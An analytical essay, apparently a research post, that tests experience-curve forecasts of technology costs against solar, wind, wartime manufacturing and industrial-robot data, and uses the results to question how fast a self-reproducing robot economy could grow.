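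Wright's law would have erred in the other direction for large solar plants, predicting too high a cost. Between 2010 and 2020, the world's solar capacity grew 17-fold, about four doublings, and the cost of electricity from new large plants fell from 38.1 to 5.7 cents per kilowatt-hour. The exponent of 0.38 that Lafond and colleagues found for modules implies a 23% fall per doubling and a final cost of about 13 cents. The actual fall was 37% per doubling. So a forecaster who knew exactly how much capacity the world would build, and used an exponent fitted to four decades of data, would still have been wrong by a factor of 2.3 after ten years. The comparison is rough because the cost of electricity also depends on installation and finance, but a forecaster using one curve for a whole product has to ignore extra costs of this sort.

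The 2013 forecast for 2030 was 2 cents for home systems, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The top of that range is 27 times the bottom, which shows how imprecise the method is 20 years ahead. New large plants cost 4.3 cents worldwide in 2024 (IRENA, 2025). If large plants should cost two thirds as much as home systems, their cost would have to fall by about 18% a year to match the central forecast by 2030.

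### Forecasting each part separately

One way to reduce such errors is to forecast the parts of a cost separately. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, November 2026) does this for solar and wind power, using about 20,000 data points. The cost of solar modules and the other costs of building a solar plant have both fallen by about 12% a year since 1990. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs of building a wind farm haven't fallen. Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest that larger turbines are harder to install, which cancels out the savings from what builders learn.

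The study's median forecast for 2050 is therefore much lower for solar power, at 0.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, than for wind, at 4.3 cents. Wind approaches a floor of about 3.5 cents. A forecaster who fitted one curve to the total cost of wind power would expect the decline to continue, because the falling cost of turbines would hide the part of the cost that doesn't fall.

The main solar forecast uses Moore's law and assumes that past trends continue. Deployment can't keep growing at its present rate, because solar and wind would then supply all useful energy by about 2036. The study also uses Wright's law with plausible deployment scenarios, and this gives a forecast of 1.2 to 1.5 cents for solar power in 2050. The choice of law changes the forecast by a factor of 1.5 to 1.9, which is small compared with the other uncertainties, according to the study.

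Baumgärtner and Farmer tested the national part of their model by fitting it to five-year windows and predicting later years. Its two-year-ahead forecasts of how far each country's building costs would differ from the world average correlated with the actual differences at about 0.78 for solar power and 0.63 for wind. Baumgärtner and Farmer did not test the worldwide trends this way, because with only two short series any test would be meaningless. For those trends they rely mainly on the earlier hindcasts of many technologies. Solar building costs in the 42 countries with data also move together so closely that they contain only about five independent series. The 2050 forecasts are therefore less well tested than the size of the dataset suggests.

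### Curves against experts

*Comparing expert elicitation and model based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* checked past expert forecasts and forecasts from statistical models, including Wright's and Moore's laws, against the actual costs of six energy technologies in 2019. The models' ranges captured the true cost more often, and their central forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*. The experts also tended to give narrower ranges than the models for 2030, which looks like overconfidence given their record.

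The researchers say that six technologies are too few to show that models are better in general. Both methods also gave central forecasts that were higher than the actual costs for five of the six technologies, according to CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, which mentions new climate and energy policies as a possible reason.

Other energy forecasts have erred in the same direction. Vatankhah Ghadim reports in *Are we too pessimistic?* that most studies have overestimated the cost of renewable energy, partly because they used inaccurate learning curves. The review covered 40 studies and 150 long-term scenarios of solar, wind and battery costs, according to pv magazine's *The future arrived early* (2025).

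A simpler cause of error is an outdated starting cost. Baumgärtner and Farmer compared their forecasts with about 570 scenarios from the large models that climate researchers use. About 85% of the scenarios had higher solar costs in 2040 than the study's median forecast. Many of them started from outdated costs, and once Baumgärtner and Farmer corrected the starting values, most agreed with the median, so the models' rates of decline were roughly right. Forecasts for humanoid robots could easily start from the wrong price too, because prices are changing quickly and makers sell few robots at a settled market price.

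Cost forecasts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of nuclear power costs in the United States were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. Solar panels and batteries attract attention today because they did unusually well, so past forecasts for them will tend to look too pessimistic.

### Products that never entered the data

The same problem affects the hindcasts. The dataset of Nagy and colleagues included only technologies with at least ten consecutive years of figures for both cost and output, in a unit whose meaning stayed the same. This excluded products that failed within ten years or that nobody measured. Most of the data also came from earlier research on experience curves, and researchers are more likely to publish a curve when costs have fallen.

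Farmer and Lafond narrowed the sample further, from 66 technologies to the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. The 13 they left out include crude oil, petrol, maize, gas pipelines and nuclear power, whose cost rose by about 14% a year in their data. This suited their study of technologies that improve, but they chose the 53 using the full record, including later data that a forecaster partway through would not have had. Lafond and colleagues, who warn of "a strong sample bias", started from these 53 and removed two more, one because it had no output data and the other because its output had not grown.

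They also had to estimate how much of each product the industry had made before its record began, which gives odd results for slow-growing products. Milk has an exponent of 2.6, which would mean that its cost falls by 83% each time the total amount of milk ever produced doubles. The method was largely untested, and the exponent reflects the estimate of early output more than it reflects changes in dairy farming.

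Farmer and Lafond checked whether their results depended on particular technologies by repeatedly removing half of them at random. The errors grew similarly each time. This is good evidence that no single technology drives the result, but the test can't correct for failures missing from the original sample, because every random half is drawn from that sample.

The published error rates therefore apply to products whose costs are already known to fall. Even in a sample drawn largely from studies of progress, about one technology in five showed no clear improvement. Anyone forecasting robot costs has to allow for the possibility that they won't clearly fall, as well as for the usual 1.5-fold error after ten years. The early price cuts on humanoids don't establish that production costs are falling, since a few years of lower prices can just as easily reflect thin margins or simpler models.

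## Whether volume or the passage of time lowers costs

Even when production costs have clearly fallen, the record may not show why. Under Wright's law, costs fall as more units are made. Under the generalised Moore's law, they fall as time passes. Time here stands for everything that would have improved the product regardless of how many units were made, such as research, better machines and ideas borrowed from other industries. Forethought's loop depends on Wright's law, because robots that build robots can speed up production but not the passage of time.

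### Sahal's identity

Sahal pointed out in 1979 that steady growth makes the two explanations look the same, as Lafond and colleagues recount in their 2017 study of experience curves. Suppose cost falls at a rate m whatever the volume, and output grows at a rate g:

cost = c₀·e^(−mt)

x = x₀·e^(gt)

Here x is cumulative output, which grows at the same rate as yearly output once growth has been steady for some time. The second equation gives t = ln(x/x₀)/g. Putting this into the first gives

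cost = c₀·(x/x₀)^(−m/g)

If cost falls at a steady rate m a year regardless of production, and cumulative output grows at a steady rate g, the data will still fit Wright's law, with a learning exponent of w = m/g. Conversely, if cost depends only on cumulative output, the same growth in output will make cost fall at a steady rate of w·g a year, which looks like Moore's law.

Real products follow the identity closely. Nagy and colleagues estimated m, g and w separately for their technologies, and w was close to m/g for most of them. Lafond and colleagues got the same result with a different statistical model. So when output has grown steadily, a straight line on logarithmic axes is no evidence of whether volume or the passage of time lowered costs.

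A forecaster doesn't need to know whether volume or time lowers costs if output keeps growing at its past rate. Suppose a product's cost has fallen by 10% a year while its output has grown by 20% a year (both as continuous rates). The fitted exponent is 0.5, which corresponds to a learning rate of 29%. If output keeps growing by 20% a year, the volume-based and time-based laws both predict that cost will fall by 63% over the next ten years.

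If cumulative output started to double every month, it would grow 4,096-fold in a year. A product that cost $10,000 at the start of that year would then cost $156 under Wright's law and about $9,050 under Moore's law.

The difference is even larger in Forethought's feedback loop, where lower costs speed up growth. The table starts from a one-year robot doubling time and assumes, as Forethought does, that the growth rate doubles each time cost halves.

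| What lowered costs in the past | Years to a billionfold expansion | Robot doubling time at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Volume only (w = 0.5) | 2.9 | 17 minutes |
| Time only (10% a year) | 13.8 | 3 months |

The laws in both rows fit the same past data perfectly. A forecaster can't choose between them by collecting more years of data from steady growth or by comparing hindcast scores, since both laws would score equally well.

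### When cheaper products sell more

The economist William Nordhaus made the best-known case against reading the curve as cause and effect in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* (2014). He was concerned with climate models, in which an inflated learning rate makes it seem cheap to lower a favoured technology's cost by producing more of it. His model has two equations, which Lafond and colleagues restate in their wartime study.

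In the first, cost falls for two reasons. Time lowers it at a rate a, and experience lowers it with a true exponent b. If z is the growth rate of cumulative output, then

rate of cost decline = a + b·z

In the second, output grows for two reasons. Demand rises at a rate d because of outside causes such as higher incomes, and it also responds to price. The elasticity ε is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If price follows cost, then

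growth of output = d + ε·(rate of cost decline)

With steady growth, output and cumulative output grow at the same rate, so the two equations can be solved together:

rate of cost decline = (a + bd)/(1 − bε)

growth of cumulative output = (aε + d)/(1 − bε)

An analyst who fits an ordinary experience curve measures the first divided by the second:

measured exponent = (a + bd)/(aε + d)

If the time trend is 2% a year (a = 0.02), the true exponent is 0.1, outside demand growth is 5% a year (d = 0.05) and the elasticity is 1, then the measured exponent is 0.025/0.07, or 0.36. An analyst would report a learning rate of 22% when the true rate is 7%. The 22% figure is close to the rate for solar panels and to Forethought's middle case. After a billionfold expansion, an exponent of 0.36 would cut a one-year doubling time to about five hours, compared with six and a half weeks for the true exponent.

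Changing one assumption at a time shows where the error comes from:

| Assumptions | True exponent | Measured exponent | Measured learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.10 | 0.36 | 22% |
| Experience has no effect | 0 | 0.29 | 18% |
| Demand doesn't respond to price | 0.10 | 0.50 | 29% |
| No time trend | 0.10 | 0.10 | 7% |

The second row weakens the case for the experience curve the most, since a product with no learning at all would still appear to have a sizable learning rate. Thompson found a similar result in a 2012 simulation where cost depended only on time and persistent random shocks, and demand responded to price. Ordinary regressions still found an effect of experience.

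The last two rows show that the response of demand to price makes the error smaller in this model, because the extra sales raise the growth rate by which the analyst divides. This is less expected, since critics often name that response as the main problem. The error disappears only when there is no time trend. Real data also contain shocks, and the response of demand can then bias a regression even without a time trend, but a forecaster first needs to know the size of the time trend.

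### Why adding a time trend rarely settles it

A regression that includes both cumulative output and time usually cannot separate their effects on cost, because the two rise together. Cumulative output is a running total, so it smooths out the booms and slumps in production that might have distinguished it from time. For the US Army Air Forces between January 1942 and January 1944, the monthly growth of output typically varied by 4.7 percentage points, and the growth of cumulative output by only 0.6.

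When experience and time increase together, small changes in the data change how much of an effect is attributed to each. Lafond and colleagues list several cases. Papineau found in 2006 that adding a time trend greatly reduced the estimated effect of experience for renewable energy. In Nordhaus's data, some exponents changed more than tenfold when he added a time trend. Levitt, List and Syverson, who studied defects in a car plant, found that the effects of time and experience had opposite signs in weekly data, but not in the more plentiful daily data.

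Experience may still matter despite these failures, because peacetime records of steadily growing products contain too little information to separate its effect from that of time. Separating the two requires either a detailed account of what changed inside a factory or a period in which output stopped rising steadily over time.

### Inside the wartime plants

Liberty ships were for decades the standard example of learning by doing. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1999) reports that sixteen American shipyards delivered 2,699 of these welded cargo ships in four years, all to one design. In 1965 Rapping attributed the large fall in labour hours per ship to what workers and organisations had learned from production.

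Thompson went back to the yards' records and found two other causes. The yards had installed much more equipment per worker than earlier researchers had assumed. The quality of their ships had also fallen, as measured by the chance that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to threaten its crew. In a 1997 draft, he attributed virtually all the productivity gain at Calship, one of the largest yards, to equipment, lower quality, new production technology and fuller use of capacity. In the version he published in 2001, he made the weaker claim that estimates of learning are sensitive to the new equipment figures and that part of the gain came at the expense of quality.

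A shipyard that buys more cranes needs fewer workers per ship, but someone has to build the cranes. This matters especially for robots, because if they become cheaper through added equipment, the work of building that equipment offsets part of the labour saving, and the factories may not reproduce much faster.

Mishina rejected experience as the source of the savings at Boeing's B-17 plant for a different reason. He too allowed for changes in equipment, and found that productivity stopped improving when Boeing cut production, although the plant was still gaining experience. Design changes are an unlikely explanation, because Boeing had settled the basic design after 134 of the plant's 6,981 bombers.

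His case doesn't support Moore's law either, because time kept passing after the improvement stopped. The B-17 suggests that improvement depended on the *rate* of production. In a robot boom that rate would be rising too, so the forecast could hold despite this objection while the boom lasted.

Newer machinery may also explain some of the apparent time trend. In a 1993 study of individual plants, the effect of calendar time disappeared or reversed when Bahk and Gort controlled for the age of each plant's equipment. This suggests that progress from outside the plants had reached them through newer machines.

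### Improvement without production

In 2014, Funk and Magee found that some technologies improve substantially before commercial production begins. Production experience can't explain this progress, so it has to come from research, either on the product itself or in related fields.

In a second study, Magee and colleagues (2016) looked for fields in which experience had not grown exponentially. Costs in those fields still fell exponentially, as Moore's law predicts, and the experience curve did not hold. But they measured experience by the number of patents a field produced each year, so the result is weaker evidence about factory output than it first seems.

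Both findings show that progress can happen without production, but production may still contribute once it begins. A laboratory can improve the efficiency of a solar cell without a factory, but it can't easily discover which step on an assembly line causes most breakages.

The effects of research and volume may also be hard to separate, even in principle. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (2000) studied a large maker of speciality chemicals and found that experience and cost were most closely linked for products whose production process the company had specifically researched. One explanation is that managers pay for research on products they expect to make in large quantities. In that case, volume lowers costs by prompting research, and it does so with a delay. A forecaster who assumes that each doubling of robots brings the usual saving, however fast the doublings come, is also assuming that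 the research happens equally fast.

### The Second World War as a test

Wartime data help separate the effects of volume and time in a way that peacetime data do not, because output did not rise steadily over the war. American defence spending rose almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942, then output levelled off and fell. Demand also depended much more on military needs than on price. An official review board noted in 1943 that in war "the criterion is not low costs but victory". The government had listed price among its twelve criteria for placing contracts in 1940, but by March 1942 it had cut the list to three and dropped price.

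Lafond and colleagues used this period to estimate the effects of experience and time together. They assembled three datasets:

- **Labour hours.** This set has 152 monthly series of the hours needed per unit. It covers 124 combinations of aircraft and plant, five types of ship and 23 products, mostly motor vehicles, from Ford's archive.
- **Unit costs.** For 523 military products of every kind, the set gives one early and one late cost. The costs come from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives.
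- **Contract prices.** These are monthly price indices for branches of the War Department from January 1942 to August 1945. The main estimate uses seven branches and leaves out the Quartermaster, which bought goods such as clothing and whose prices rose.

They also had to estimate how much experience manufacturers had before the war. American companies had made about 62,000 aircraft before the war and made about 296,000 during it, so the researchers assumed that prior experience with each aircraft model in the unit-cost data equalled about a fifth of that model's wartime total. For trucks, prewar experience was twice the wartime total, and for radar it was practically zero. The main estimates for labour hours don't include this correction.

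For two of the datasets, the researchers compared changes in cost with changes in cumulative output, as in the 2017 study, but they used monthly changes and added a constant. The constant is the time trend, or how much cost would fall in a month with no production. The unit-cost data have only two dates per product, so the researchers compared the total changes between those dates.

| Dataset | Exponent without a time trend | Exponent with a time trend | Learning rate with a time trend | Fall in cost per month due to time | Share of the fall due to time |
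|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 0.253 | 0.217 | 14% | 2.2% | 33% |
| Contract prices | 0.189 | 0.106 | 7% | 0.4% | 54% |
| Unit costs | 0.098 | 0.055 | 4% | 0.4% | 60% |

Experience still matters in every row after the regression accounts for time, which contradicts the strongest version of the sceptics' case, that time alone lowers costs. But for contract prices and unit costs, a forecaster who left out the time trend would overstate the exponent by almost 80%. Monthly output had a negligible effect once the regression included experience and time, which is evidence against Mishina's explanation for most of these products.

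The shares in the last column apply only to the war, because they depend on how fast output was growing. A forecaster needs the exponents to predict costs in a boom. With the contract-price figures, if cumulative output doubled every month, experience would lower cost by about 7% a month and time by 0.4%. Time's share would then be about 6%, although the exponent and the time trend hadn't changed.

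These data also cover much faster growth than the peacetime hindcasts do. Cumulative output in the labour-hours data doubled every three to four months on average, though this overstates the pace because the data are not corrected for earlier experience. In the unit-cost data, cumulative output doubled about every nine months.

### How firm the wartime estimates are

The figures in the table come from the 2020 preprint, and the published study seems to have left its results essentially unchanged. The 2022 article by Lafond and colleagues in the *Journal of Economic History* keeps the main conclusion that experience and outside progress were both important, "in roughly similar proportions". Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer's *Online Appendix for "Can stimulating demand drive costs down?"* (2021), which accompanies the article, repeats the labour exponent of 0.217 and its one-third share for time.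 It describes this exponent as about four times the unit-cost exponent, which is consistent with the value of 0.055 for unit costs. It also reports the contract-price exponent of 0.106 in a robustness check.

The correlation between production, cumulative production and time, which the article also calls weak, is weak only by the standards of this field. The war reduced the correlation between cumulative output and time but did not eliminate it. In the preprint, that correlation is 0.59 for unit costs, 0.81 for labour hours and 0.86 for contract prices, while comparable figures for the chemical industry are all above 0.9.

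Several of the checks in the appendix change the results:

- When Lafond and colleagues used the previous month's experience in place of the current month's, the labour exponent fell by half, from 0.217 to 0.109. The time trend rose to 3.6% a month, more than half of the total fall in labour hours.
- When they let each War Department branch have its own time trend, the effect of experience on contract prices vanished. The exponent was 0.004 with the sign reversed, and its standard error was so large that 0.106 remained possible. The labour exponent barely moved.
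- If manufacturers had only a twentieth of the estimated prewar experience, time would explain the whole fall in contract prices. An error of that size is unlikely, and an error of a factor of two would leave the main conclusion intact.
- If experience fades, as some earlier studies suggest, the best fit for labour hours has about a third of it surviving after a year. Time's share then rises from 33% to 46%.

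Most of these checks favour time over volume, but some features of wartime production point the other way. Material prices and wages rose, which hid part of the learning, although adding a general price index to the regressions made little difference. Suppliers also had little reason to cut costs, because the government renegotiated contracts afterwards and paid for the costs they could demonstrate. A robot maker competing for customers would have more reason to cut them.

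The contract-price result is the weakest. With only seven series, the exponent of 0.106 is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The labour result is much more precise, but most of its series track single plants. Procurement officers may have sent more orders to the plants that were improving fastest, in which case productivity gains would have caused the increase in volume.

Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, tested for reverse causation in the aircraft industry and found clear signs of it in ordinary learning regressions on his data. To get around the problem, he isolated the part of each plant's demand that came from military strategy rather than from the plant itself, using the national output of each broad type of aircraft, excluding that plant's own output. If the military decided that it needed more bombers and fewer fighters, every bomber plant would receive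 more orders whether or not it was efficient.

Volume still had an effect. Productivity in the average plant rose by about a third of a percent for each additional 1% of demand. The productivity measure covers capital as well as labour, so Thompson's objection about extra equipment has less force here. Ilzetzki measured the response to current demand rather than to cumulative output, so the figure isn't a learning exponent, but it is good evidence that orders can cause improvement.

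In the year after an increase in demand, productivity grew 60–100% more at plants already running near capacity than at plants with capacity to spare. The plants near capacity moved from building aircraft almost by hand to using production lines, sent work to subcontractors and did more to reduce absenteeism. Ilzetzki (*American Economic Review*, 2024) calls this "learning by necessity", because managers made these changes when they had no easier way to meet their orders.

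An all-out robot boom would put nearly every plant in that position, so the gains might be unusually large at first. But a plant moves from handmade products to a production line only once. Ilzetzki's result is therefore better evidence for the early doublings, when robot makers still have such changes to make, than for the last ones.

### The robot calculation with wartime exponents

Forethought's carrying-capacity calculation multiplies the number of robots by a billion and shortens a one-year doubling time in proportion to the fall in cost. Its middle case, an exponent of a third, ends with a doubling time of nine hours. An exponent of w divides the starting time by 10^(9w), so the wartime exponents give much slower growth:

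| Exponent | Robot doubling time after a billionfold expansion | Years to get there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.217 (labour hours) | 4 days | 6.6 |
| 0.106 (contract prices) | 6 weeks | 12.1 |
| 0.055 (unit costs) | 4 months | 17.8 |

Without learning, the same expansion would take 30 years. Even the smallest exponent speeds up growth considerably, but doubling still takes months.

The second and third rows are the better guide to robots. Unit costs and contract prices include materials, equipment and overheads, which a self-reproducing factory has to supply and which labour hours leave out. The labour figures also come mostly from aircraft, which improved much faster than other military goods. The four-day result is fragile, since using the exponent of 0.109 from the check with the previous month's experience gives more than five weeks. The six-week result is uncertain too. Moving its exponent up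 or down by one standard error gives a range from 16 days to about three and a half months.

A defender of Forethought might reply that 1940s weapons are a poor model for robots, and that the wartime data should only be used to correct the exponent from other industries. Allowing for time reduced the wartime exponents by 14% to 44%. The same reductions would lower Forethought's middle exponent from 0.33 to between 0.29 and 0.19, giving a final doubling time of one to eight days. This assumes that peacetime estimates contain the same bias as the wartime ones. The bias is much larger in Nordhaus's example, because output grows slowly there and more of the effect of time can be mistaken for learning.

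All of these calculations omit the effect of time. In the war data, costs fell with time as well as with experience, and there is no reason to expect outside progress to stop when a robot boom begins. The next table therefore applies each dataset's time trend along with its experience exponent.

| Exponent and yearly time trend | Robot doubling time after a billionfold expansion | Years to get there |
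|---|---|---|
| 0.217 and 26% (labour hours) | 36 hours | 3.8 |
| 0.106 and 5% (contract prices) | 26 days | 9.5 |
| 0.055 and 5% (unit costs) | 9 weeks | 12.9 |

The expansion in the first row takes less time than in Forethought's middle case (4.3 years), even though the exponent is much smaller. A trend of 26% a year is exceptional and probably couldn't last, since it comes from an aircraft industry that was converting to mass production. The other two rows are more believable. They imply that doubling times would fall from a year to between one and two months over roughly a decade, which is much slower than in Forethought's middle case but still a large acceleration.

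Attributing more of past progress to time therefore greatly lowers the forecast's top speed, because progress that comes with time doesn't speed up when output surges. It delays the expansion by less, because outside progress has time to lower costs in the early years, when the number of robots is still doubling about once a year.

### Whether AI research could speed up the time trend

A time trend in costs includes the effects of research, new materials and methods that spread from other factories, because the regression doesn't measure these separately. Lafond and colleagues could not find monthly research spending for each product, and they note that military research grew very fast during the war. In peacetime the trend is steady largely because the number of people doing such work changes slowly. AI systems that could do research would remove this reason for the trend to stay steady.

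There is evidence of progress before production begins, which Wright's law does not easily explain. If laboratories can lower costs before a factory exists, a large increase in research could lower them without more units being produced.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose production experience has no effect at all, and robots get cheaper by 10% a year because of research. Suppose AI then multiplies the pace of that research:

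| Speed of cost-reducing research | Yearly rate of cost decline | Years to a billionfold expansion | Robot doubling time at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 10% | 13.8 | 3 months |
| Twice as fast | 20% | 9.7 | 7 weeks |
| Five times as fast | 50% | 5.5 | 3 weeks |
| Ten times as fast | 100% | 3.4 | 12 days |

The rates are continuous, so a rate of 100% means that cost falls by 63% in a year. Even with no learning from production, a tenfold speed-up would complete the expansion sooner than Forethought's middle case. The final doubling time would still be days rather than hours. So if AI greatly accelerates research, whether volume or time lowers costs matters much less for the date of an industrial explosion, although it still affects the top speed.

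The multiple is difficult to estimate. The trend was much faster in wartime aircraft production than in ordinary industry. *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (Pueyo, 2019) cites Nordhaus's estimate of about 1% a year for ordinary industry, based on US data. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the aircraft figure measures labour hours in a young industry and Nordhaus's measures costs across many established ones, but they suggest that the rate isn't fixed.

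More researchers wouldn't speed up every part of the trend equally. AI could quickly redesign a gearbox or simulate a new production line, but a test of whether the gearbox lasts five years is harder to shorten. And if Bahk and Gort are right that outside progress reaches a plant through newer machines, research lowers costs only as fast as factories install those machines. The delay would be serious in an economy that replaces its equipment slowly, but it would matter less in a robot boom because most equipment would be new.

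Pueyo expects information technology to change the pace of innovation and allow faster gains in energy efficiency, but only until efficiency approaches its physical limits, because thermodynamics sets a minimum on the energy that production requires. He also argues that people and institutions can respond only so quickly to accelerating innovation. This constraint would slow AI-directed manufacturing most in its first stage, while human workers still have to carry out each new design.

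Research and production would also still depend on each other. Ilzetzki found that aircraft plants with large wartime output patented more in the following decade, but only if they had been running near capacity. Engineers in full factories learned which problems were worth solving. AI researchers would need to learn the same thing, and they could learn some of it only by building robots in large numbers and finding out where they fail.

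## Which learning rate fits robots

Forethought based its range for n, from 1 to 5, on eight estimates, almost all for things other than robots. Four come from the 62 technologies that Nagy and colleagues studied. Three come from *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which examines how much research it takes to sustain progress. The last comes from the investment firm ARK Invest and is for industrial robots, the programmable arms that weld and lift in factories.

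| Sector | Doublings per halving (n) | Learning rate | Source | What has to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% | Nagy and colleagues | Units made |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% | Nagy and colleagues | Units made |
| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% | Nagy and colleagues | Units made |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% | Nagy and colleagues | Units made |
| Aggregate economy | 3 | 21% | Bloom and colleagues | Research |
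| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 97% | Bloom and colleagues | Research |
| Agriculture | 2–10 | 7–29% | Bloom and colleagues | Research |
| Industrial robots | 1 | 50% | ARK Invest | Units made |

Forethought sets the chip figure aside as an outlier.

### Products that resemble robots

Knowing a product's sector narrows the estimate of its learning exponent very little. Within chemicals alone, halving a product's cost takes anywhere from one to ten doublings of cumulative production.

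The mostly electrical goods, with n between 2 and 5, seem a closer match for robots than hardware does. Nagy and colleagues' hardware data include transistors and memory chips, which became cheaper largely because manufacturers made them smaller, but a robot that lifts boxes has to stay big and strong enough to lift them.

Forethought's range also leaves out the slower half of three rows. Robots contain gears, castings and batteries, and some of these could easily have learning rates as low as those of the slower chemicals. If n were 10, a billionfold expansion would cut a one-year doubling time only to about six and a half weeks and take 12.6 years instead of just over four.

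### Research effort in place of units made

Bloom and colleagues don't count units at all. They model progress as

growth rate of A = α·A^(−β)·S

where A is productivity, S is research effort (spending on research divided by the wage of skilled workers) and α is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Adding up progress over time makes A roughly proportional to total past research raised to the power 1/β. Total research therefore has to double β times for productivity to double, which halves the cost if input prices stay the same. This is why Forethought can use β as if it were n.

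The 2017 working paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* reports that American productivity grew by about 1.5% a year while research productivity fell by about 5%. Dividing the second rate by the first gives a β slightly above 3. For chips, the rates were 35% and 7%, which gives 0.2. Most of the crop estimates lie between 2.5 and 7.2, and the estimate for corn is either 7.2 or 4.5, depending on the version.

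Forethought uses these figures because research on robots might double each time the number of robots doubles, since twice as many robots would provide twice as much opportunity to gather data and run experiments. This is not guaranteed. If research doubled only once for every two doublings of robots, an n of 3 would become 6 and the learning rate would fall from 21% to 11%. If AI expanded research faster than factories expanded production, the learning rate would be higher than 21%.

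The learning rate for computer chips depends heavily on whether it is measured against units made or research effort. Halving the cost of hardware takes 1 to 2.5 doublings of units made. For chips, it takes only a fifth of a doubling of research effort, because the number of chips grew far faster than the effort that went into designing them. Forethought's middle case is the figure for the aggregate economy, so it doesn't come from an experience curve in Wright's sense. It is still a reasonable guess, since it falls inside three of the four ranges based on units made.

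Forethought's table omits the working paper's estimates for listed companies, which run from 0.9 to 1.8 and would favour faster learning. But these estimates measure growth in sales, market value, employment or sales per worker rather than falling costs, and the main sample includes only decades in which a company grew.

### ARK's forecast for 2025

ARK's curve is the only one fitted to robots, and enough time has passed to check it. In *Industrial Robot Cost Declines Should Trigger Tipping Points in Demand*, Korus (2017) applied Wright's law to past prices and production and found a learning rate of roughly 50%. ARK therefore forecast that an industrial robot would cost less than $11,000 by 2025. BCG expected about $24,000 because it thought material costs would slow the decline. Korus replied that 3D printing could cut material use by up to 75%.

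The forecast in ARK Invest's *Industrial Robot Cost Decline* (2017) is in 2015 dollars and ignores improvements in performance. In 2019 the firm wondered whether it had been too cautious. *ARK Disrupt Issue 169* compared Baxter, which had sold for $25,000 in 2012, with a two-armed robot that Berkeley researchers thought they could produce for $5,000, though the lower figure was a laboratory's estimate rather than a commercial price.

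The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, counts 542,000 robots installed in 2024 in *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025). Its *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) gives a market value for installations of $16.7 billion, evidently for the same year. The average robot therefore cost about $30,800. American consumer prices had risen by about a third since 2015, so this is about $23,000 in the forecast's 2015 dollars. BCG's forecast was almost exactly right, but the actual price was more than twice ARK's figure.

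These are 2024 prices, but prices are very unlikely to halve within a year. The average had hardly changed since 2023, when it was about $30,500, judging by IFR's *TOP 5 Global Robotics Trends 2025* (2025) and *Record of 4 Million Robots Working in Factories Worldwide*.

ARK's forecast of sales volume was even less accurate. It expected cheap robots to raise annual sales from 380,000 in 2017 to 3.4 million in 2025. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* puts installations in 2025 at just over 600,000 and forecasts 806,000 for 2029.

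Because the volume is missing, we can't tell whether the learning rate itself was wrong. Edwards (2019), in *IFR report*, gives 2018 sales of $16.5 billion for 422,000 robots, or $39,100 each. After inflation, the average price fell by 37% between 2018 and 2024, while factories installed roughly 2.9 million more robots. The implied learning rate is 33% if manufacturers had made 2.4 million robots by the end of 2018, about the number then in operation, and 44% if they had made 4 million, including those already scrapped.

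Both rates are a little below ARK's 50%. With the 2018 price as the starting point and the actual volume, ARK's curve would have given a 2024 price of $17,000 to $21,000 in 2015 dollars, which is still too low but much closer than $11,000. Most of the error seems to have come from the sales forecast. Any forecast that bases its volume on its own predicted price declines runs the same risk.

This check can't establish a learning rate of 33% or 44% either. It uses only two dates and covers about one doubling of output. The 2018 value is also a projection from national associations' figures, as Edwards notes. The average also depends on which robots people buy. China accounted for 59% of installations in 2025, and Chinese makers supplied 55% of that market, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). If Chinese robots are cheaper, a growing share of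 them lowers the average even when no manufacturer cuts its costs.

ARK's own evidence had a similar weakness. Robot prices had fallen by about 40% in the decade before its forecast, which at a 50% learning rate implies less than one doubling of cumulative output. With so little growth over ten years, the data can't separate the effect of experience from the effect of time. ARK did have one good argument that prices tracked costs, which was that the gross margins of listed robot companies had stayed fairly stable.

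The consultancy Deloitte estimates that industrial robot prices have recently fallen by about 3.2%, apparently per year. It forecasts that a million robots will be sold in 2030 for $21 billion, an average of $21,000 each.

### Humanoid and quadruped prices

Margins on humanoids have been very unstable. The best public figures come from Unitree, a Chinese company that makes humanoids and quadrupeds and listed its shares in Shanghai in 2026. Its prospectus, *招股说明书* (2026), gives revenue for each type of robot. Unit sales come from Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* and China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026), and gross margins come from 郑 (2026), in *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发*. These figures can be used to estimate what each humanoid cost to make, excluding research and overheads.

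| Year | Humanoids sold | Average price (yuan) | Gross margin | Production cost per robot (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 593,000 | 88% | 73,000 |
| 2024 | 410 | 261,000 | 69% | 80,000 |
| 2025 | 5,217 | 166,000 | 63% | 61,000 |

Unitree's price fell by 72% in two years, but its production cost fell by only 16%. In 2024 the price more than halved while the cost went up. An experience curve fitted to these prices would mostly measure how Unitree's profit margin shrank.

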